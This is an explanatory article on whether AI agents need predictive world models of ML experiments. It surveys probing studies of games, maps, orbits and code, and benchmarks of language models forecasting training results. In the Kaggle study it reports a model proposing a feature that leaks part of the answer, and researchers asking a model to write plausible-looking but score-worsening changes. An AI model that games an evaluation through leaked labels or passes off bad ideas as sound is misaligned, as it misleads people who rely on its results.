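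Karpathy's agent is close to the one-step case because it judges each change by the next score. In a longer project, an agent also has to predict the combined effect of several changes and weigh it against the runs they would use up. For example, a bigger model may score worse until the agent has also lowered the learning rate and changed the batch size. An agent that judges each change by the next score would give up after the first one.

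### Which assumptions fail for research

The theorem is about the agent's own environment, which doesn't have to be physical. The states in Richens and colleagues' experiments are abstract. If an agent works in a training setup, its states are versions of the code with their logs, its actions are edits and runs, and the model the theorem implies is a model of training. The theorem therefore supports the idea of a research world model, but it isn't an argument for giving the agent physical knowledge.

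It transfers to real research only in part, though, because several of its assumptions fail:

- **No deadline.** The agent in the theorem may take as long as it likes to reach a state. A researcher has a budget. Cifuentes warns that adding a penalty for time might make his version of the result false.
- **A way back from every state.** An agent can restore yesterday's code, but not yesterday's GPU hours.
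- **A small, fixed world.** The proof relies on returning to the same state again and again. A researcher usually tries a particular change once or twice, and the number of programs it could write has no practical limit.
- **Known competence.** Regret compares an agent with the best possible one. Nobody knows what the best possible researcher would achieve with a given budget, so nobody can show that an automated researcher has low regret.

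Partial visibility is less of a problem. An agent sees the score and perhaps the loss curve, but can't take in the millions of parameters behind them. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) extends the theorem to partially visible environments if the agent can start over. An automated researcher can do this by restoring the code and the random seed. The result still requires the agent to be optimal on a rich set of goals.

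Researchers also move between setups, testing ideas on a small model in order to use them on a large one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Richens and Everitt that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it has low regret across many changes to the process that generates its data. Richens and colleagues show that such an agent needs strictly more knowledge than one that pursues new goals in a fixed environment. Transferring findings from small models to large ones would be closer to this causal case than to the bets about diverging runs.

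If research were enough like the environments in the theorems' proofs, an agent that could do well from the start on a wide range of long research goals would have to contain a predictive model of its experiments. An agent that has only one goal, or that can fail many times first, may not need one.

### Letting the environment answer

In the betting example, the agent has to bet with its first action, before any of the ten runs has started. If it could bet afterwards, it could launch ten runs at the high learning rate and use the fraction that diverged as its estimate of the divergence rate. The standard error of this estimate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10), or about 0.14, the same as the error bound for a perfect agent on ten-run goals. An agent that knew nothing about the divergence rate beforehand would therefore learn roughly as much from ten runs as the theorem guarantees for an agent that can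 bet correctly without them.

Rodney Brooks considered internal models optional and proposed that the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues argue mainly against that view, but they accept that in some domains it isn't feasible to learn a model good enough for long plans. An agent there has to learn by trial and error as it acts, and it can learn only as fast as it can interact with its environment. For an automated researcher, that limit is the speed of its training runs.

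How much forecasts matter depends on the number of candidate ideas and the number of runs the agent has compute for. An agent with 16 ideas and compute for 16 runs can test them all, so a forecast might save some compute but wouldn't change the outcome. If it has compute for only one run, it must rely on the forecast to choose which idea to test. Language models have made ideas very easy to generate while training remains slow, so laboratories are moving towards having more ideas than they can test. Exceptions include the five-minute runs in Karpathy's setup and other tasks with quick, inexpensive tests, where systems that work largely by trial have done well.

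### What a forecast is worth in runs

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for comparing forecasts with trials. If an agent runs only the idea that its forecaster ranks highest, it gets on average √R² times the gain that the best idea would have given. The rule measures both gains relative to the average idea and assumes that gains and forecasts follow a normal distribution.

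The rule comes from regression to the mean. Let ρ be the correlation between forecasts and gains, so that ρ = √R². Under the bell curve, an idea whose forecast is z standard deviations above the average forecast has an expected gain ρz standard deviations above the average gain. Let mₙ be the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve. Measured in standard deviations above the average gain, the expected gain is ρmₙ for the top-ranked of n ideas and mₙ for the best one, so the ratio of the two is ρ.

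The best of 16 ideas is expected to lie 1.77 standard deviations above the average. The most accurate of the five language models that Bansal and colleagues tested had an R² of 0.49, so ρ is 0.7 and its top-ranked idea is expected to lie about 1.24 standard deviations above the average. An agent without a forecaster would have to run about six randomly chosen ideas and keep the best to match that, since m₆ is 1.27. The least accurate model had an R² of 0.13, so its top-ranked idea is expected to lie about 0.64 standard deviations above the average. That is between the expected best of two random ideas (m₂ is 0.56) and the expected best of three (m₃ is 0.85).

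Running one experiment instead of six saves 635 dollars and more than 200 GPU hours at the median cost per experiment that Wang and colleagues computed. In Karpathy's setup, it saves 25 minutes. Bansal and colleagues note that a bad choice of experiment is most wasteful when a single experiment may require training a new model.

Forecasts also gain value as the list of ideas grows:

| Ideas | Best idea, in standard deviations | Top pick with R² = 0.49 | Random runs needed to match it | Top pick with R² = 0.13 | Random runs needed to match it |
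|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | about 6 | 0.64 | 2 to 3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | about 16 | 0.90 | 3 to 4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | just over 50 | 1.17 | about 5 |

The better forecaster benefits far more from a long list of ideas. With a thousand to choose from, its advice is worth more than 50 runs, compared with only about five for the weak forecaster. An agent that can generate ideas with almost no effort therefore has a strong reason to improve its forecasts, especially if each run is expensive.

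An agent can also combine forecasting with trial. It can use the forecaster with R² = 0.49 to pick three of the 16 ideas, run those three and keep the best. Under the same assumptions, this gains at least 1.5 standard deviations, about as much as running ten randomly chosen ideas and keeping the best.

### Where the rule breaks

The rule can fail badly when gains don't follow a bell curve. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, most ideas changed the score very little and a few changed it a lot. In an extreme case, 999 ordinary ideas have gains that average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and one exceptional idea has a gain of 100. A forecaster that predicts every ordinary gain exactly, but predicts zero for the exceptional idea, has an R² of about 0.09. By the rule, its top pick should gain about 30, but it actually gains about 3. If a forecaster instead ranked the exceptional idea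 first, its top pick would gain 100, even if it couldn't predict the ordinary gains at all.

Trial and error would take many runs to solve this problem, since six random runs would find the exceptional idea only 0.6% of the time. If progress in AI depends mostly on such ideas, a forecaster's ability to recognise them matters more than its average accuracy, and R² is a poor measure of that ability.

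R² also depends on which ideas are on the list. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of their ideas to be ones that would worsen the score, to spread the results more evenly. An agent choosing among ideas that all look promising faces a harder problem. If the real gains were half as spread out and the forecasts had the same random error, an R² of 0.49 would fall to 0.19. The top pick would then give 44% of the best idea's gain instead of 70%, and the best idea's gain would also be smaller.

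Noise in the scores favours forecasting. The comparison with random runs assumed that a run measures an idea's true gain exactly, but scores vary with the random seed. If this variation is as large as the spread of the true gains, the measured gains have an R² of 0.5 with the true ones. Running all 16 ideas once and keeping the one with the best score would then capture about 71% of the best idea's gain. A forecaster with an R² of 0.49 against the true gains would capture almost as much without running any of them.

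The rule covers a single choice, but research involves a series of choices. Running an idea adds a result to the agent's log and may improve its next forecasts, whereas forecasting only uses what the agent already knows. The agent may therefore do better to run an idea whose result it can't predict than one it expects to produce a small gain.

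## Studies of what language models represent about games, physics and programs

Researchers can test the critics' premise that language models lack a world model. They can look inside a model for a representation of the world that produced its training data, or check whether its predictions are all consistent with a single world. In most of these studies, researchers trained a small model from scratch on one kind of data, such as the moves of a game, so that they knew what a correct world model would contain. The findings apply only loosely to commercial language models, which have far more parameters and are trained on far more varied text.

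### Reading a board out of a network

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a string of square names such as "D6", and the model learned to predict the next one. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% after. Memorizing games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

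The model might have been tracking the board, or it might have learned a long list of rules of thumb about which squares tend to follow which. To find out, Li and colleagues used a probe, a small separate network that tries to read a fact from a model's activations (the numbers that each layer passes on to the next). The method works as follows:

1. Feed games to the trained model and record its activations after each move.
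2. Use an ordinary Othello program to work out the true board, with each square black, white or empty.
3. Train the probe on 80% of these examples to predict the squares from the activations.
4. Count its mistakes on the other 20%.
5. Repeat everything on a model with random parameters, in case the probe is working out the board by itself.

At the trained model's best layer, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. On the random model its error never fell below 25%, so training must have produced most of the information the probe was reading. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got at least 20% wrong even on the trained model.

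A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, but the model might not use it. Li and colleagues tested this by adjusting the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black, and then letting the model finish its calculation. If the model was using its representation of the board, it should predict the moves that were legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors, whereas they would have averaged 2.68 if the change had made no difference. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce.

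Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found a simpler representation of the board in the same model. They showed that a linear probe can read the board if its labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white", where "mine" refers to the pieces of the player about to move. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

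Other evidence suggests that these models represent the board incompletely. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, retrained an Othello model to write out the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one, so the model had learned enough of the board for its original task. They also cite a 2024 analysis that describes an Othello model's internal calculations as a bag of heuristics.

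### Good directions from a bad map

Predicting legal moves can be a very weak test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Connect-4 board with 1,000 rows and seven columns, on which players drop discs until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, will pick a legal one more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

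A harder test used taxi trips in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three did very well by ordinary standards. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and a probe could read the taxi's position more than 90% of the time. The shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

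The harder test compares two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model with a consistent map should accept the same ones for each. Vafa and colleagues call this test compression. Their distinction test checks whether a model identifies the continuations that are legal from one place but not from another. They also forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

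| Training routes | Compression (perfect = 1) | Distinction, recall (perfect = 1) | Valid routes, 10% of turns forced | Valid routes, 75% of turns forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues drew the map that best fitted the random-walk model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent, and that a few mistakes in following a good map could not explain the errors.

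Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since examined the random-walk model's activations and disagree. They could read 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to move the taxi to another intersection, the model usually chose the turn that led to the goal from there. The model also encoded the direction of the destination. It represented the map well but sometimes lost track of the taxi's location, mostly on long trips that were still far from their goal, which were very rare in its training data. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised the share of trips without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

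Beckmann and colleagues reverse the 2024 conclusion about the random-walk model, but not about the others. In the shortest-route model, only 13% of intersections met the same 90% standard. So a model trained on strings of turns can learn a good map of a physical place without any sensor, but whether it does depends heavily on its training data.

The 2024 study tested eight language models, including GPT-4, on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but scored only 0.21 on compression. This means that when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, GPT-4 often judged new clues differently depending on which set it had seen. All eight models are now old. The tests also require a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, which suits street maps but not training runs.

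### Kepler without Newton

Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he had found that they move in ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², explains the ellipses and applies to problems that Kepler's description doesn't cover. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits has found anything like Newton's law.

A model with 109 million parameters, trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999. Researchers then gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets in our own solar system and trained it further to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, although a model that already represented masses and distances should have needed little further training.

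A larger version of the test used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind the model's predicted forces. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. In a check where a simple method predicted the forces from the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

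Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on commercial models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and 10 force values and had to fill in the other values. Most of the results were poor. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so a model that could recite Newton's law might not have recognized that it applied. The study as a whole can only test for a world model that the researchers specify in advance.

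Ziming Liu, whose essay calls for research world models, and colleagues studied the orbit problem in *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026). They traced the failure partly to how the 2025 model received its data. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so it had to learn which bins were next to each other, and had done so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead supplied exact coordinates and added small random errors to the training inputs, so that the model learned to handle its own mistakes.

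The model then learned different representations depending on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100 positions, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. With only two, they encoded the gravitational force, with an R² of about 0.999. The model given 100 positions made more accurate long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise.

An accurate forecaster therefore doesn't need to represent the underlying law, and in this case did better without it. But forecasting without the law works only while nothing interferes with the orbit. If the sun's mass doubled halfway through, the planet would leave its ellipse, and a forecaster that continued the old curve would be wrong. Someone who knew the force law would only have to double the force. A research world model has to predict the effects of interventions, so representing the law matters more for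 it than for an astronomer. Liu and colleagues speculate that only Newtonian models can cope with situations very unlike their training data.

### Predicting what a program will do

To test whether a language model has a world model of software, researchers give it a program and an input and ask for the output, without letting it run the code. For example, a program might start with a total of 0 and, for each number in a list, double the total and add the number. With the list 3, 1, 4, the total goes from 0 to 3, then 7, then 18, so the correct output is 18. CRUXEval, a standard test of this kind, uses 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines.

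Most language models learn code as text. *CWM* (FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, which also learned from execution traces, or records of what happens as a program runs. A trace lists the program's variables, the line that runs next, the variables after that line, and so on until the program ends. A model that learns to predict traces is a world model in the sense that it predicts the next state from a state and an action. Meta collected traces from more than 120 million Python functions. It also recorded 3 million sessions in which an agent tried to fix software, and trained the model to predict both what the agent would do and how the computer would respond. Meta kept the sessions in which the agent failed because they also show how the environment behaves.

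The finished model has 32 billion parameters, and Meta reported a score of 94.3% on CRUXEval's output test. *Debugging code world models* (2026) measured 85.0% in its own set-up and found that strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the failures. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) found, contrary to earlier results, that suitably trained models can reliably predict the output of code they have written themselves.

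Researchers can no longer learn much about the strongest models by testing them on short functions. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test built from 371 Python and C++ programs. Models had to give the output on a short and a longer input, and then the values of certain variables during and just after a loop. In one case, a loop runs 5 times on the short input and 1,002 times on the longer one. The models could reason in writing before answering, except in the last row below.

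| Model | Output, short input | Output, longer input | Variables during the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% | 11.8% |

These scores contradict the claim that language models have no world model of software. They also show that this world model is unreliable, and that much of it works only when a language model can write out its steps. On an algorithm from NetworkX, a widely used software library, only 6 of 120 answers were right even in the best setting. Chen and colleagues warn that the longer inputs differ from the short ones in more than length, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to length alone.

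A model can get better at predicting program execution without getting better at programming. Chen and colleagues cite a Meta experiment on a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model. Adding execution traces to its training raised its CRUXEval output score from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. A likely reason is that an agent fixing software can run the tests in seconds. An agent choosing between expensive training runs has much more to gain from a good prediction.

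### From printed output to a training result

A training run is also a program, so in principle someone could work out its result line by line. But training even a small model with 10 million parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, at roughly six per parameter per token. GPT-5.6 Sol already gets almost a quarter of Chen and colleagues' longer inputs wrong. Simulating every operation with a language model would also take far more computing power than the run itself. A useful forecast of a training run has to skip the individual steps, just as an ellipse describes an orbit without tracing the motion step by step.

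Some questions about a training run are still only about executing the code. Suppose training takes 1,000 steps, the warmdown ratio is 0.7, and the learning rate falls linearly to zero. You can work out from the code that the rate starts to fall at step 300 and reaches half its peak at step 650. But predicting whether the final score will be better than with a ratio of 0.5 requires knowing how the model's parameters respond to the data, and the main evidence for that comes from other runs.

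The two orbit studies are an example. Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better than exact coordinates. Liu and colleagues also found that bins could work better when there was plenty of training data and no added noise. But once they had tuned both methods and added the right amount of noise, exact coordinates worked better at every dataset size. Nobody could have learned this by reading the code, and even a researcher who had run the first comparison would probably have mispredicted the second.

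A high score on execution tests is good evidence that an automated researcher can write and debug a training script, but weak evidence that it can tell which script is worth running.

### Working with an incomplete model

The shortest-route model had a very poor map, yet it would have given excellent directions to a driver who always followed them. It failed when detours forced it off familiar routes. An automated researcher with an equally patchy model of training might rank small changes to a familiar recipe well but go wrong on ideas unlike anything in its training data, which are often the ideas researchers are looking for. Unlike the route model, it can test its most promising ideas and correct its forecasts before building on them.

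An automated researcher's training data may matter a great deal too. Published papers mostly report recipes that worked, so they resemble the shortest routes. A log of varied experiments, including failures, is more like the random walks, and the model trained on those had the best map and handled far more detours. This is only an analogy, since a street map is far simpler than a training run, but it favours Liu's plan to train automated researchers on large numbers of toy experiments.

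## Tests of whether language models can forecast AI experiments

The most direct way to test for a research world model is to show a language model the plan of an experiment and ask it to forecast the result. Researchers have done this with ideas from published papers, tiny networks trained on artificial data, and entries to machine-learning competitions. In the main versions, the model has no log of earlier runs in the same setup, so it has to rely on something like a researcher's intuition about experiments.

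### Picking the better of two published ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of ideas that were compared in the same conference paper. A pair might be two ways of jailbreaking a language model (getting it to answer requests it should refuse). The forecaster reads a description of each idea and of the benchmarks, then predicts which idea scored better on more of the benchmarks.

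Wen and colleagues use a search agent to find and summarize related papers, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then predicts the winner. They first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs with known winners. The finished system picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and reasoning models of the time, such as o3, scored about the same. On a sample of 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42% with no search agent, 39% with the abstracts of related papers and 53% with summaries of the full papers.

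Wen and colleagues describe the untuned scores as no better than random guessing, but the score expected from random guessing depends on how one guesses. They showed the model each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. Flipping a coin each time would give a correct answer for only 25% of pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the same rule and therefore puts random guessing at 25%. If GPT-4.1 had chosen consistently across both orders in 80% of the pairs, a score of 52% would mean that it was right in 65% of those. The untuned models may have been better at predicting the winner than the comparison with 50% suggests.

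Wen and colleagues took several precautions against leakage, the risk that the forecaster had already read the results:

- Every test pair includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended.
- The search agent could only use papers from before that date.
- The descriptions leave out all results, and students checked them against the original papers.

A forecaster could also score well by always choosing the newer or more complicated idea. The system's accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, and adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea didn't lead the system to choose it. Wen and colleagues then had a language model suggest 289 other superficial cues, such as heavier mathematics. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the cue favoured the winner and 69% where it favoured the loser. The system seems to rely on such cues somewhat,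 but it is usually right even when they favour the loser.

The cleanest test, by Wen and colleagues, used 35 unpublished ideas for new ways of prompting language models. A language model had generated about half of them and researchers the rest. Researchers then implemented the ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Such a test has to include implementation because a good idea should lead to better research and not simply appear novel, as Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) write in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. After dropping ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 comparisons between a new idea and its baseline, and the system predicted 21 of them correctly (63.6%). Coin flips would do at least that well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas did worse than their baselines, always choosing the baseline would also have scored above 50%.

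### What newer models changed

Mule and colleagues ran a similar test on 869 pairs from public leaderboards. GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 61.1% without fine-tuning, well above the 25% that coin flips would give under the two-order rule. A fine-tuned model with only 8 billion parameters scored 77.1%. Another fine-tuned version of the small model scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, although it had not trained on pairs from their collection. Newer general models can therefore forecast to some extent without fine-tuning, but in this test a much smaller model trained on past results did better.

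The leaderboard test has weaknesses that the 2025 test avoided. It can compare results from different papers, which may have used different settings, and some of the leaderboards may have been in GPT-5's training text. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, with results from 2024 or later, GPT-5 scored 46% and the best fine-tuned model 49%. Many of those pairs probably had close results, because Mule and colleagues did not filter them by gap size.

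### Tiny networks on artificial data

*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the leakage problem by using artificial datasets. Each of its 500 questions describes a dataset and three training recipes, with code, and the forecaster has to pick the recipe that will score best. In one dataset, a network has to learn the curve sin(2πx) − tanh(2 tanh(2x)) from 256 points. Ren and colleagues trained every recipe with ten random seeds and kept a question only if the best recipe's worst run beat every run of the other two, so the test contains no close calls.

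Random guessing gives 33%, and the best models scored about 76%. To find out how accuracy depends on the number of recipes, k, Ren and colleagues also tried versions with two, five and ten. The results fitted a simple formula:

accuracy ≈ a + (1 − a)/k

This is what would happen if the model knew the answer to a share *a* of the questions and guessed the rest. A score of 76% with three recipes gives *a* = 0.64, so the formula predicts a score of 68% with ten.

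The questions fall into three groups of roughly equal size. In the first, the recipes differ only in the optimizer, the rule that uses the slope of the loss to decide how much to change each parameter. In the second, they differ only in the architecture, which covers the type of network, its width and depth, and how its layers connect. In the third, they can differ in both.

| | Overall | Optimizer only | Architecture only |
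|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.4% | 87% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.0% | 86% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.2% | 84% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 60.2% | 70% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.6% | 51% | 49% |
| Best of ten researchers (50 questions) | 66.0% | 75% | 64% |

Optimizer questions are easier because a forecaster can often answer them with a rule of thumb. In a short run, the recipe that moves the parameters furthest without becoming unstable tends to win. Adam changes a parameter by about the learning rate η at each step, so it can move the parameter by about ηT in T steps. Adagrad's steps shrink during training, which limits its total movement to about 2η√T. With 1,024 steps and the same learning rate, Adam can move a parameter 16 times as far, so a forecaster that knows this can usually choose Adam without considering the data.

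Architecture questions have no comparable shortcut. Width, depth and normalization (rescaling the numbers that pass between layers) affect one another, and the best combination also depends on the task. Ren and colleagues kept the largest network in each question to at most twice the size of the smallest, which limits how much a forecaster can gain by choosing the biggest. General ability doesn't seem to help much either. GPT-4o did better on these questions than GPT-6 Astra, though it is two years older. With 170 questions, Astra's score of 38% isn't clearly above guessing.

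### When only the data changes

The best recipe often depends on the data. To test whether language models account for this, Ren and colleagues built 52 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair offer the same three recipes but use different datasets, chosen so that a different recipe wins on each. A forecaster that ignores the data gives the same answer to both questions and gets at most one right, so it can't score above 50%. The four models in this test scored between 46% and 50%, and changed their answer in only 6% to 23% of the pairs.

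Thirteen models took a harder test with 25 such pairs. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 52%, but it got both questions right in only 3 pairs, about as many as random guessing would. Claude Opus 5 chose the same recipe in all 25 pairs.

In the formula for a research world model, the dataset is part of the environment E. These models' predictions depend mostly on the intervention a and little on the dataset. This may do little harm when predicting small changes to a standard recipe, because pairs in which the dataset alone changed which option won were rare. It matters much more for a laboratory that wants to know whether a recipe that worked on web text will also work on code.

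Bansal and colleagues' results are slightly more encouraging. They gave language models a description of the data and its first 20 rows, which improved the forecasts of Claude Opus 5.5 but not those of four other models. The improvement was so small that it may be partly due to chance.

### Twenty sentences of advice

Adding ten worked examples to the prompt made no clear difference to scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 70% on a sample of questions both with and without them. Of three other models, one gained 3 points and the other two lost 2 and 4. The ten human participants also didn't noticeably improve as they answered more questions. Each question has its own dataset and recipes, so knowing one answer helps little with the next. Wang and colleagues found that records from the forecaster's own research setup are more useful.

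General rules helped some models more than examples did. Ren and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 answer new questions in batches of 50 and name the principles behind each answer. Principles gained credit for right answers and lost it for wrong ones. After each batch, another language model merged duplicates and narrowed rules that were too broad. One remaining rule is that on a certain type of classification task, the loss stays near chance level until the parameters have moved a long way, so the recipe with the largest stable steps tends to do best in a very short run.

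GPT-4o's score on a set of 50 questions rose from 53.2% to 67.6% when its prompt included the 20 highest-scoring principles, which brought it close to Claude Opus 5's score without them. The principles didn't consistently improve the score of Opus 5, which had written them, presumably because they gave it no new information. The principles about optimizers were right 74% to 90% of the time, and the published examples about architecture were right only 63% to 65% of the time.

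These results seem to conflict with Liu's view that AI research still lacks the language for its own intuitions, since, at least for optimizers, 20 short statements transferred much of a strong model's skill to a weaker one. A simple statistical model using 87 features of each question also did well, scoring 74.2%, and a hand-built decision rule scored 78.2%, slightly more than any language model. Ren and colleagues developed both using answers to questions of the same kind, which the language models didn't have. But if a fixed rule can score 78%, a high score is weak evidence that a forecaster has a detailed model of how training works.

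### Predicting the size of an improvement

An agent may also need to know how large a gain to expect. Bansal and colleagues asked language models to predict this as a number. They used eight tasks from past competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, including predicting taxi fares, spotting toxic comments and recognizing dog breeds. For each task, they started from working code that would have placed near the middle of the leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 then each proposed and coded 12 changes per task, 288 in total. Bansal and colleagues dropped failed runs and unusable answers, which left 269 changes to analyse.

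Bansal and colleagues gave five language models the task, the current code and its score, the idea and the exact change to the code, and asked them to predict the new score. Because the tasks use different scales, the researchers measured every score change in standard deviations (σ) of the real score changes on the same task.

| | R² | Slope of forecast against result | Average result per 1σ forecast | Right direction |
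|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80σ | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72σ | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68σ | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72σ | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62σ | 69% |

All five models predicted the direction of a change better than its size, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. For ideas that improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2σ on average.

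Even so, an agent should shrink the five models' forecasts by 20% to 40% rather than scale them up. Large results are partly due to things no forecaster could have known, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem to have underestimated the largest ones. An agent needs to know how large a change to expect when a model predicts 1σ, which is the slope of results against forecasts. R² is the product of that slope and the slope of forecasts against results. For Opus 5.5, R² is 0.49 and the slope of forecasts against results is 0.61, so the agent should expect 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.8σ. By the same measure, the other four models also predict changes that are too large.

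### A dog-breed classifier

One idea from GPT-6 Astra shows how a reasonable forecast can fail. The existing code for the dog-breed task turns each photo into 2,048 numbers, using a network already trained on other pictures. It then trains a simple classifier to identify the breed from these numbers, and uses the classifier's weights as the starting point for the last layer of a neural network, which it trains further.

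Bansal and colleagues had asked Astra for a change that would look sensible but make the score worse. Astra proposed a tenfold increase in the simple classifier's L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, by changing one setting in the code from 0.3 to 0.03. The justification it gave was that smaller weights would be a better starting point because the classifier has to learn from thousands of features with few photos per breed.

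Opus 5.5 predicted that the change would worsen the score by 1.29σ, and Kimi K3 predicted a loss of 0.17σ, but the score improved by 1.00σ. Astra's argument was meant only to make a bad idea look good, but it may have been correct. The penalty applies only to the starting point, and later training can partly undo it, but that would explain a small loss better than a clear gain.

One of Opus 5.5's successes is also less impressive than it looks. In another task, the code has to predict who received a free pizza after asking strangers for one online. Fable 5.1 proposed using a column that records whether the giver's username is known. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ and the result was 2.75σ, whereas Kimi K3 predicted a loss. The giver can be known only if somebody gave a pizza, so the column reveals part of the answer. Spotting this requires careful reading but no knowledge of how training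 works. Such large changes also count heavily in R².

The forecasts were much better on some tasks than on others. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds, while Astra ranged from 0.81 on a table of numerical data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so chance accounts for part of the error, and the highest achievable R² is unknown. The competitions are also well known, so the models may have read about what worked in them. An automated researcher working on a new problem would not have that advantage.

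### Does longer reasoning help?

Most current models have a setting for how much they reason in writing before they answer. In Bansal and colleagues' test, moving from the lowest to the highest setting raised R² from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for Astra. It made little difference for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Ren and colleagues found no consistent gain on their questions. When models reasoned for longer, they discussed the recipes in more detail but usually made the same choice. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' intuition is more like alchemy than science, since longer reasoning does improve answers in mathematics.

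The two results may conflict less than they seem to. If forecasts and results follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the chance of picking the better of two ideas is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For Opus 5.5, ρ rose from 0.59 to 0.70, which raises this chance from 70% to 75%. Ren and colleagues tested each level of effort on 50 questions and say they could not have detected a difference below about 7 points, so they could easily have missed a 5-point improvement like this one.

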